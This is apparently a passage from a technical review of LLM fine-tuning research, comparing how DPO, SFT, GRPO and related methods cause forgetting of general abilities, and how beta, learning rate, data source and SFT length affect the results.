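In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested whether capability changes smoothly with β. He ran DPO at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, on three base models with 7 billion parameters (Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5). Each run used LoRA and took 200 steps of four preference pairs each. Pollanen measured how strongly each model preferred correct behaviour on 14 short test items, including three on logic and three on arithmetic. Scores are differences in log-probability per token, and a positive score means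 the model prefers the correct behaviour. The table shows some of the Mistral results.

| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Negation | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +2.81 | +4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | +2.66 | +3.75 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | +2.67 | +3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | +2.71 | +3.83 | 5.0 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | +2.72 | +3.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | +2.67 | +3.17 | 5.0 |
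| 0.100 | −0.38 | +2.47 | +2.02 | 8.3 |

The logic score was positive only at a few values of β near 0.01, and a different random seed could change its sign. Arithmetic performance barely changed. Qwen's scores varied smoothly with β, and LLaMA-2's logic score was poor at every setting Pollanen reports.

Three logic items are too few to support a claim about general reasoning. At β = 0.01, Mistral's average of +0.04 came from scores of −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the model still preferred the wrong answer on two of the three. Its GSM8K accuracy was highest at β = 0.02, where its logic score was slightly negative. Pollanen interprets this mismatch as damage to reasoning that the benchmark does not detect, but it could equally mean that the three items measure reasoning poorly.

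In LLaMA-2, the margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs, so a developer who chose the run with the largest margin would have picked one of the weakest at logic. In Mistral the correlation was +0.27, so the relationship does not hold for every model. Reward margins are also multiplied by β, which makes them hard to compare between runs with different values of β. It is safer to conclude that a large margin is no evidence of preserved capability, and Yuan's results on financial filings also support this conclusion.

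Pollanen also tested whether returning β to its earlier value would undo the damage. He trained one set of Mistral models for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and a second set for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the logic score averaged +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second (p = 0.032 in a paired t-test, but 0.0625 in a test with weaker assumptions).

The damage persisted after β came back down, but the earlier, higher β may not have caused it. The second set had twice as much training, and the study had no 400-step run at β = 0.01 for comparison. Pollanen describes a larger β as more "alignment pressure," which fits the gradient only early in training, because a larger β also makes the updates fade sooner.

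### Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer

The usual remedy for displacement is to reward the chosen answer directly, by adding an SFT loss with a weight α:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The new term's gradient does not contain σ(−m), so it keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer after the DPO updates have become small. It also penalises solutions in which both answers lose probability, whereas the DPO loss is the same for all solutions with the same gap.

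Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a Llama-3-8B model and judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark in which one model compares another's answers with those of GPT-4. A weight of 0.03 did best, raising the length-corrected win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the uncorrected rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in the right order rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. The benefit is small, and choosing the weight on the same benchmark may have made it look larger.

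The best weight also depends on whether the software sums or averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that with a weight of 0.5, the weighted SFT loss was about equal to the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4. For answers of this length, that is plausible only as an average per token. A weight of 0.03 would have a much stronger effect in code that sums the log-probabilities, as the formula above does, than in code that averages them.

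In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but removing the pairs with similar answers raised the rate more. Weakening the updates on rejected answers is another option, but it might make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that these updates may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT.

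Adding an SFT term to keep the chosen answers likely does not necessarily protect tasks outside the training data. In the single-author Yuan study (by a different Yuan from the HyPO paper), which gave this term a weight of 0.5, routing accuracy fell by 30 points even though the chosen answers ended almost as likely as they had started. At least 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected answers, whose average probability per token ended about a million times lower than under the reference model.

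Yuan also found that the correct answers on the three test tasks became less likely, with log-probability per token falling by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. A fall of 1.47 leaves each token with about 23% of its former probability on average. On extraction, the correct answers fell less than incorrect ones in the same format, which fell by 0.34 to 0.47. But the size of the fall did not predict lost accuracy well. Tool calls lost about 70% as much log-probability as routing but only 3.5 points of accuracy. Yuan suggests that a tool call's fixed structure may keep most of the answer correct, whereas a routing answer is a single label with no surrounding structure to constrain it.

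## What decides how much a model forgets: the data, the distance moved or the learning rate?

The same training method can barely lower benchmark accuracy in one study and lower it by many points in another, so the loss function alone does not determine how much a model forgets. Some researchers attribute forgetting to how far the model's answers move from those it gave before training. Others attribute it to the source of the training answers or to a learning rate that is too high. These explanations overlap because the data and the learning rate both affect how far the answers move.

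### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. The SFT answers came from outside sources, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval.

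GRPO improved accuracy on the new tasks while scores on old tasks barely changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and the trade-off was worst in mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with higher scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

To explain the gap, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one they found was

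$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big],$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the fine-tuned model and x is a prompt from the new task. This divergence averages over answers from the starting model, whereas the penalty in the RLHF objective averages over answers from the trained one. It is large when the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that used to be common. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

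The most thorough test of the idea used an image network small enough to train about 500 times per method. The network first learned from 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. Fine-tuning then taught it only whether a digit was even or odd, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so each digit had five acceptable labels.

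Suppose the starting network, given an even digit, assigns a probability of 0.16 to each of the five even labels and 0.04 to each odd label. If fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 0.198 and 0.002, the network is right 99% of the time and the divergence is 0.43. If fine-tuning instead gives the label "0" a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the other labels, the network is right about as often, but the divergence is 3.61. One of the SFT versions trained the network towards this second result by labelling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

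A quadratic curve based on the divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and GRPO runs fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less accurately, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. For the language models, the R² for divergence was 0.71.

Divergence and forgetting could correlate simply because longer or harsher training increases both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the divergence directly. They calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the starting network's own probabilities, then trained on those labels with SFT. The network forgot less than it did with GRPO, which is good evidence that forgetting depends on which correct solution the network learns, at least in this small setting.

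*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) changes the starting point. Base models whose pretraining included a small share of specialist text needed less adaptation during fine-tuning and forgot less, although their general loss was similar before fine-tuning. This fits the distance explanation, but less adaptation also meant less aggressive training, so the result does not separate the effect of distance from that of aggressive training.

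A check by another group, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. It compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one using answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the other using correct answers that the starting model had generated itself. Across two small models and three tasks, the correlation was 0.52 (R² of 0.27 for a linear fit).

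GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the smaller divergence forgot less in only two of the six. Divergence was an even less reliable guide to forgetting across tasks. One model had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO and lost nothing, while another had a divergence of 3.0 after SFT and lost 14 points. Divergence can reveal large differences in forgetting between runs on one task, but no single value is safe for every task.

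### Whose answers the model trains on

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might protect old abilities. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by testing four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of answers | Raises correct answers only | Also lowers wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
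| A fixed outside set | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and applies SFT only to the correct ones. SimPO used the same correct answers as SFT, paired with wrong answers from another model. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar for 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, and similar for SimPO and SFT. On-policy data therefore mattered more than negative examples.

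The reason may be that filtering a model's own answers changes the model as little as possible. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, keeping only its correct answers, in the same proportions, gives a distribution with a divergence of −log 0.4, or 0.92, from the original, measured in the direction used in the RLHF penalty. No other always-correct distribution is closer to the original. If SFT instead trains the model to always give one correct answer that had a probability of 10%, the divergence is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeated filtering and training leads to the closest correct solution, but their proof assumes conditions that real neural networks do not fully meet.

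Chen and colleagues found the same advantage for on-policy training on larger models. The table shows the change in percentage points on the task the model was trained on and the average loss on other tasks, where a negative loss is a gain. The SFT answers came from the 70-billion-parameter model. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Starting model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
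|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The other tasks include two safety tests, so these are not purely losses of knowledge or reasoning. Some of the damage also looks like a change in behaviour. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, but training on number puzzles probably didn't erase everything the model needs for chat.

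Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except when Llama was trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy method, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues concluded that the on-policy data provided most of the protection against forgetting.

They explain this with the two directions of KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer in the target data. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which penalises a model for giving answers that the target makes unlikely. The reverse divergence is "mode-seeking", which means the model can settle on one group of good answers and ignore the rest. Reinforcement learning might therefore seem more likely to destroy old abilities, since the model could abandon one group for another.

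Chen and colleagues used bell curves to show when the opposite happens. The target has an "old" curve for existing knowledge and a "new" one for the task. A model with only one curve has to move it away from the old position. At equal success on the new task, it loses slightly more of the overlap with the old curve under the reverse divergence (0.70) than under the forward one (0.64). A model with two curves can instead move the spare one toward the new target. The reverse divergence then leaves the old curve almost unchanged, while the forward divergence also takes probability from it and loses 0.12 of the overlap.

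The simulation's results also depend on the learning rate. With two curves, the forward method forgot heavily at a rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the task at 0.01, the only two rates tried. A rate between them might have done better. The reverse method also began to forget when the new target was farther away, as the distance explanation predicts.

The answers used for training also have to be regenerated as the model changes. SFT on answers generated once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of every epoch, Qwen models reached an accuracy similar to or higher than that of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

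### What this implies for DPO

Neither group tested DPO, and SimPO is a poor stand-in for it. Both are offline methods when DPO is used in its usual form, with fixed pairs written by other models. Yet in the matched comparison by Thede and colleagues, DPO on fixed pairs lost only about a fifth as much as SFT. SimPO also has no reference model, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained it with learning rates at least 50 times higher than the one in CapTrack's main DPO runs.

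The original DPO recipe samples its pairs only once, from the starting checkpoint. The closest case in *Retaining by Doing* is SFT on answers generated once by the starting model, which did not prevent forgetting. Sampling new pairs before each round of DPO should keep the data closer to the current model and may reduce forgetting. New pairs can still do harm if the two answers in each pair are too similar, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where on-policy DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

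### How much the learning rate explains

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that many reports of severe forgetting come from learning rates that were too high. They trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of 10,100 medical calculations with worked reasoning. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ raised the models' average score on general benchmarks from 38.1% to 69.2% and reduced their average on medical calculations from 55.8% to 53.4%. (This is a different group from the Lin and colleagues who studied the alignment tax of RLHF.)

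The lower rate kept 31 more points of general accuracy but scored 2.4 points lower on the trained task. The difference on the trained task varied by model. Qwen2.5-3B lost 5.1 points, while Gemma3-4B gained 0.8. Lin and colleagues also found that a low rate did not always eliminate general losses.

Their theoretical argument gives an upper limit on the general loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}}\;\le\;k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

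Here Δ is the required improvement on the new data, λ is the effective size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. The formula gives only an upper limit, so smaller steps lower the maximum possible forgetting but may not always reduce the actual amount.

The largest safe step also depends on the data. In their analysis, it is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of tokens per example to which the model assigns low probability. Cutting s from 16 to 4 would double the safe step. Their results on classifying shopping products fit this. When the training answers contained only a short label, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶, but when they also contained reasoning, the lower rate was better. Text from other models or people usually contains more low-probability tokens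 than a model's own answers, so it may need a lower learning rate.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) directly tests data source against learning rate. It uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every next token. Either model can write the text on which these probabilities are compared, so the researchers could change the source of the text and keep everything else the same. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

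Their main experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student for 150 steps on medical, scientific or arithmetic problems, with three random seeds per setting. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the training text made little difference at either rate. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, text written by the teacher caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison.

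Students learned the trained tasks about as well at the lower learning rate. With the forward divergence, they averaged 71% to 73% on those tasks at both rates and with both sources of text. Forgetting varied little within each rate, and changing the direction of the divergence did little to reduce it, which also counts against a simple version of the mode-seeking account.

But distillation leaves out part of what may limit forgetting in on-policy reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers allows the model to converge on the correct solution closest to its existing behaviour. In distillation, the teacher sets the student's target at every token, so both sources of text lead toward the same target. The teacher also belonged to the same model family, and its full probability distribution is a softer target than a single answer written by someone else. The experiment shows that on-policy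 text alone does not protect against forgetting, but it does not rule out an advantage for methods that let the model reach its own solution.

### Were the earlier comparisons fair to SFT?

The learning rates for SFT alone differ by a factor of up to 100 across these studies. The table gives them in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Study | Model size | SFT | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3B | 10 to 90 | 10 to 50 (GRPO) |
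| Chen and colleagues, small models | 1B and 1.5B | 100, with a check at 10 | 100 (GRPO) |
| Chen and colleagues, larger models | 7B and 8B | 5 | 5 (GRPO) |
| Lin and colleagues, MedCalc | 3B and 4B | 1 and 5 | – |
| Piskorz and colleagues, main runs | 1B | – | 10 to 60 (distillation) |
| Thede and colleagues | 4B to 80B | 1 | 0.2 (DPO) |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tried many SFT settings, but their lowest learning rate for language models was ten times the rate that worked well for Lin and colleagues. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the MedCalc runs, raising the rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ cut that model's general score from 62.0% to 33.4%, and Shenfeld and colleagues used an even higher rate in every language-model SFT run. The two groups used different tasks and batch sizes, so the same rate may not do equal damage, but Shenfeld and colleagues' search probably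 missed some of SFT's best results.

When Chen and colleagues cut the SFT learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in their small models, the models forgot less, but their accuracy on the trained task was lower than at the higher rate, even after ten epochs. This conflicts with the claim that a low rate barely reduces accuracy on the trained task. The runs used answers generated once by the starting model, and these answers may contain less to learn than the worked medical solutions in MedCalc.

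An untuned learning rate cannot explain all of the gap in forgetting between SFT and GRPO. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, both methods used the same rate and GRPO still caused far less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also found the gap in a robot-control model with rates as low as 1 × 10⁻⁶, and in the image network with 15 rates between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻³. On-policy reinforcement learning appears to tolerate high learning rates that damage a model under SFT. It is still unclear how much of its advantage would remain against SFT at a well-chosen low rate.

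No learning rate is safe in every case. A rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ caused almost no forgetting in 150 steps of distillation, while half that rate caused heavy losses on MedCalc. Forgetting also depends on the number of updates, the batch size and the data, and a base model that was pretrained for longer may be more easily damaged at the same rate. This is also true of DPO, and Mahadik and colleagues' sweep showed that its results depend on β as well.

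### Remedies that limit movement

If a model forgets because it moves too far, restricting its movement should help. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on MedCalc:

- L2 regularisation adds a penalty that grows with the squared change in the weights.
- Weight averaging mixes the weights from before and after training.
- FLOW gives each training example a fixed weight before training, based on how difficult it is for the model.
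- TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting) reduces the influence of individual tokens that the model finds unlikely, and updates their weights throughout training.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. The general score covers benchmarks such as GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval.

| Method | Medical, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Medical, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
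|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Lowering the learning rate did more to limit forgetting than any other remedy. Plain SFT at the lower rate beat weight averaging at the higher rate on both medical score and general accuracy. Its medical score was also within 0.8 points of TALR's at the higher rate, and its general accuracy was 19 points higher than TALR's.

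TALR multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model gives the token and τ controls how sharply the weight falls for unlikely tokens. With τ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.01. The method resets τ for each batch based on how difficult the examples are. As the model learns, the weights of formerly unlikely tokens rise.

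Unlikely tokens often carry the new knowledge, such as a conversion factor in a drug calculation, so suppressing them can prevent learning. When Lin and colleagues fixed τ at 1 for Qwen3-4B, its best medical accuracy was 21.7%, compared with 58.3% when τ changed with each batch. At the lower learning rate, TALR raised the average general score by 2.5 points but lowered the medical score by 3.3 points. TALR is most useful when a task needs a higher learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it scored 12.1 points higher than plain SFT on general benchmarks and 1.7 points lower on the medical task.

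The LoRA results are a weak test of the method. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and in these runs it barely learned the task. With LoRA, Gemma scored exactly 12.41% on the general benchmarks at both learning rates, which suggests a failure other than gradual forgetting. The two Qwen models averaged 67.4% on those benchmarks at the lower rate and 66.2% at the higher one.

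Thede and colleagues tested LoRA and model merging, which combines the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original, in SFT on legal data. They measured legal accuracy and used CapTrack to measure forgetting across a wider set of abilities. Higher LoRA ranks, which allow more freedom to change the model, improved legal accuracy but increased forgetting, as did higher learning rates.

Merging produced a similar trade-off. Giving the fine-tuned model more weight made the merged model better at legal tasks but also made it forget more. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Thede and colleagues compared simple averaging with methods that keep only some of the weight changes, such as TIES, which discards the smallest ones. The methods differed in how much legal accuracy they lost for a given reduction in forgetting, but none avoided the trade-off.

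Merging can still be useful when some loss of specialist accuracy is acceptable, and a developer can try several mixtures without retraining. Thede and colleagues also ran DPO after merging the SFT model with the original. The model regained some of its legal performance and kept part of the protection against forgetting.

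## Does too much SFT before DPO make the result worse?

Two studies that varied the length of SFT before DPO got opposite results. In a chat model from 2023, extra SFT made long DPO runs harmful. In a 2026 study of security flaws in code, DPO scores kept rising as SFT increased from one epoch to five. Neither study shows how the length of SFT affected general accuracy, so most of the evidence on capability loss comes from experiments that followed SFT with reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

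### Two direct tests

In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built a chat model from Mistral 7B. They ran SFT for one to three epochs on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, then DPO for one to three epochs on UltraFeedback, with β at 0.1. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the preferred response higher in almost all training pairs, a sign of overfitting, but its chat scores did not suffer. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. When SFT ran for more than one epoch, longer DPO training lowered the score.

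The effect was small. The combinations scored between roughly 7.0 and 7.3 out of ten on MT-Bench, and each has only one score, so some of the differences could be chance. Tunstall and colleagues also used ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, but report those scores only for the finished model.

Skipping SFT did far more harm than prolonging it. The base model scored 4.76 when trained with DPO alone, compared with 7.00 after one epoch of SFT and one of DPO. Without SFT, the model had not learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

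In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. (This is a different Li from the one who compared eight training methods on GSM8K.) Each test item contains a vulnerable program and its patched version. The model has to identify the cause of the flaw in the first and recognise that the second no longer has it. For SFT, a stronger model wrote eight analyses of each program, and a judge model removed the wrong ones. For DPO, the SFT model wrote eight answers itself, and the researchers used the judge's verdicts to pair good answers with bad ones.

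DPO from the five-epoch checkpoint scored 34.9% higher, in relative terms, than DPO from the one-epoch checkpoint. ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, improved by 14.5%. It scored higher than DPO after one epoch of SFT and lower after five.

The relative figure makes the gain look larger than it is. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues report 16.94% for DPO and 14.95% for SFT alone. If both figures are for the five-epoch checkpoint, DPO added two percentage points to it, and one epoch of SFT followed by DPO reached only about 12.6%, less than five epochs of SFT alone. Most of the benefit would then have come from the better checkpoint. The results do not show that DPO itself works better after long SFT.

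GRPO, by contrast, scored 9.1% lower in relative terms when it started from the five-epoch SFT checkpoint instead of the three-epoch one. In one example, a program used the result of a memory request without checking whether the request had failed. The GRPO model that started from three epochs found the flaw, but the one that started from five missed it. A checkpoint that works well for DPO can therefore be a poor start for reinforcement learning, even on the same task.

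### Why the direct tests disagree

| | Tunstall and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-4B |
| SFT data | About 200,000 conversations | At most 15,594 programs |
| SFT epochs | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Source of the preference pairs | Other models | The SFT model itself |
| Test | Chat quality, judged by GPT-4 | Correct verdicts on vulnerable and patched code |
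| Effect of longer SFT | Long DPO runs lower the score | DPO scores rise |

The models started with different amounts to learn. Qwen3-4B correctly judged only 7.45% of the pairs of vulnerable and patched code before training, and its score was still improving after five epochs of SFT. Chat is broader and easier to learn, and Mistral may have needed only one epoch to learn most of what it could from UltraChat.

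An epoch is also a poor unit of comparison. One epoch for Tunstall and colleagues covered more examples than five epochs did for Li and colleagues, who processed at most 78,000 examples in total, counting repeats. But Li and colleagues updated the weights after every 32 examples and repeated each example more often, so their models had more opportunity to memorise.

The source of the preference pairs may matter most. Long SFT makes a model assign higher probability to text that resembles its examples, so answers written by other models can become less likely. The squeezing effect, in which probability moves to the model's most likely tokens, occurs when training pushes down a rejected answer that is already unlikely. Li and colleagues sampled their pairs from the SFT model, which should have weakened this effect. The difference in source would explain both results, but neither group tested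 this by switching the source of the pairs.

### Longer SFT before PPO

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) varied SFT over a much wider range. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, so no undisclosed earlier fine-tuning could affect the result. They ran SFT on 100,000 mathematics problems for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs, then trained each resulting model with PPO on 100,000 different problems, rewarding correct answers.

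Accuracy on mathematics rose until about eight epochs of SFT and then levelled off. Accuracy on tasks the model wasn't trained on (code, logic, tables and common sense) peaked at two to four epochs and then declined. The improvement from PPO shrank as SFT grew longer.

The decline on untrained tasks is forgetting in the usual sense, since the model had scored higher with less SFT. The smaller gains from PPO are harder to interpret. PPO used the same kind of problems as SFT, so a model that had already learned them had less to gain, even if SFT had done no harm.

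Qi and colleagues found similar effects without repeating examples, when they kept SFT to one epoch and raised the number of different examples from 50,000 to 400,000. Accuracy on mathematics improved throughout, accuracy on the other tasks fluctuated and sometimes fell, and PPO again added less. When they divided a fixed 100,000 examples between SFT and PPO, accuracy on tasks not covered in training was highest with only 10,000 examples in SFT, while accuracy on mathematics improved until SFT received about 70,000.

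The epoch counts may not apply to models stronger than this one. After one epoch of SFT, it solved 12.8% of the mathematics problems and 23.8% of the problems it was not trained on. PPO raised these scores to 17.5% and 28.2%.

### When the best SFT checkpoint does worst after GRPO

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found a stronger effect in a programming model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 5,000 programming problems with worked reasoning, saving checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem and rewarding only programs that passed every test.

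The table uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is first-try accuracy. The scores are means over three random seeds on 40 test problems, and "peak" is the highest score during GRPO.

| SFT epochs | Qwen, pass@1 before GRPO | Qwen, peak pass@10 | DeepSeek, pass@1 before GRPO | DeepSeek, peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
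| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For Qwen, the checkpoint with the best first-try accuracy became the worst model after GRPO. A developer who picked the starting checkpoint by its SFT score would have chosen that one. DeepSeek's checkpoints showed no such reversal, and all performed similarly after GRPO.

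The first two Qwen columns measure different things, so the table does not show how much GRPO changed each model. Aphale and Liu also measured pass@10 before and after GRPO with 128 samples per problem:

| SFT epochs (Qwen) | Pass@10 before | Pass@10 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.663 | 0.597 | −0.067 |
| 1.9 | 0.660 | 0.643 | −0.017 |
| 2.9 | 0.655 | 0.594 | −0.061 |
| 3.8 | 0.675 | 0.566 | −0.110 |
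| 5.8 | 0.700 | 0.553 | −0.148 |

In this evaluation, the gap between the shallowest and deepest checkpoints after GRPO is 0.044, which is less than two test problems' worth. The gap in peak scores was 0.325. Aphale and Liu do not explain why the two gaps differ so much. The number of samples should not be the cause, because both tests estimate pass@10 without bias. The larger losses after 3.8 and 5.8 epochs still suggest that long SFT made GRPO more harmful to this model, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

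### How GRPO runs out of signal

Aphale and Liu attribute the reversal to how GRPO scores each answer against its group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the expected variance of the advantages within a group is

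$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_G^2]=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g},$$

where p is the probability that an answer is correct and g is the number of answers in the group. The probability that all the rewards are identical is (1 − p)^g + p^g. With eight answers, this passes one half when p falls below 0.083. The table applies both formulas to the measured pass@1 scores.

| Checkpoint | p | Expected variance | Groups with identical rewards |
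|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 epoch, before GRPO | 0.151 | 0.112 | 27% |
| Qwen, 5.8 epochs, before GRPO | 0.187 | 0.133 | 19% |
| Qwen, 5.8 epochs, after 200 GRPO steps | 0.020 | 0.017 | 85% |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 epochs, before GRPO | 0.413 | 0.212 | 1.5% |

DeepSeek stayed far above the threshold, which fits its good results. The deepest Qwen checkpoint fell below it during GRPO, and from then on most groups provided no training signal.

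The formula does not explain why Qwen's accuracy fell. Before GRPO, the deepest checkpoint had more reward variance than the shallowest, so it should have had the stronger learning signal. Even without a signal, a model's accuracy should stay roughly the same. Aphale and Liu attribute the further decline to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. But if GRPO used the same weight decay setting as SFT, 400 steps would have shrunk the weights by less than one part in a million.

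Another weakness is that the values of p are averages over test problems, but GRPO learns from each training problem separately. If a model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average p is 0.2 and the formula gives a variance of 0.14, although every group has identical rewards.

Aphale and Liu attribute the problem to falling entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At the start of an answer, Qwen's average entropy fell from 0.227 after one epoch of SFT to 0.120 after 5.8 epochs. If only two tokens were possible, their probabilities would go from a 94/6 split to about 97/3. A model this confident tends to write similar answers, so a group of its answers is more likely to contain only failures.

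Across the 15 Qwen runs, entropy before GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the peak score. Entropy generally fell as SFT grew longer, so low entropy may be a marker of long SFT rather than the cause of the bad results. Restoring entropy with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for every token, did not help. It raised the deepest checkpoint's pass@1 to 0.600 and, by the formula, gave it a reward variance of 0.21, about the same as DeepSeek's. Yet the checkpoint's peak pass@10 was only 0.214, the lowest in the study. This was a single run, but it shows that neither high entropy nor high reward variance is enough. A small KL penalty also lowered the peak scores of both the shallowest and the deepest checkpoint.

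### Larger models, and a case of harmless memorisation

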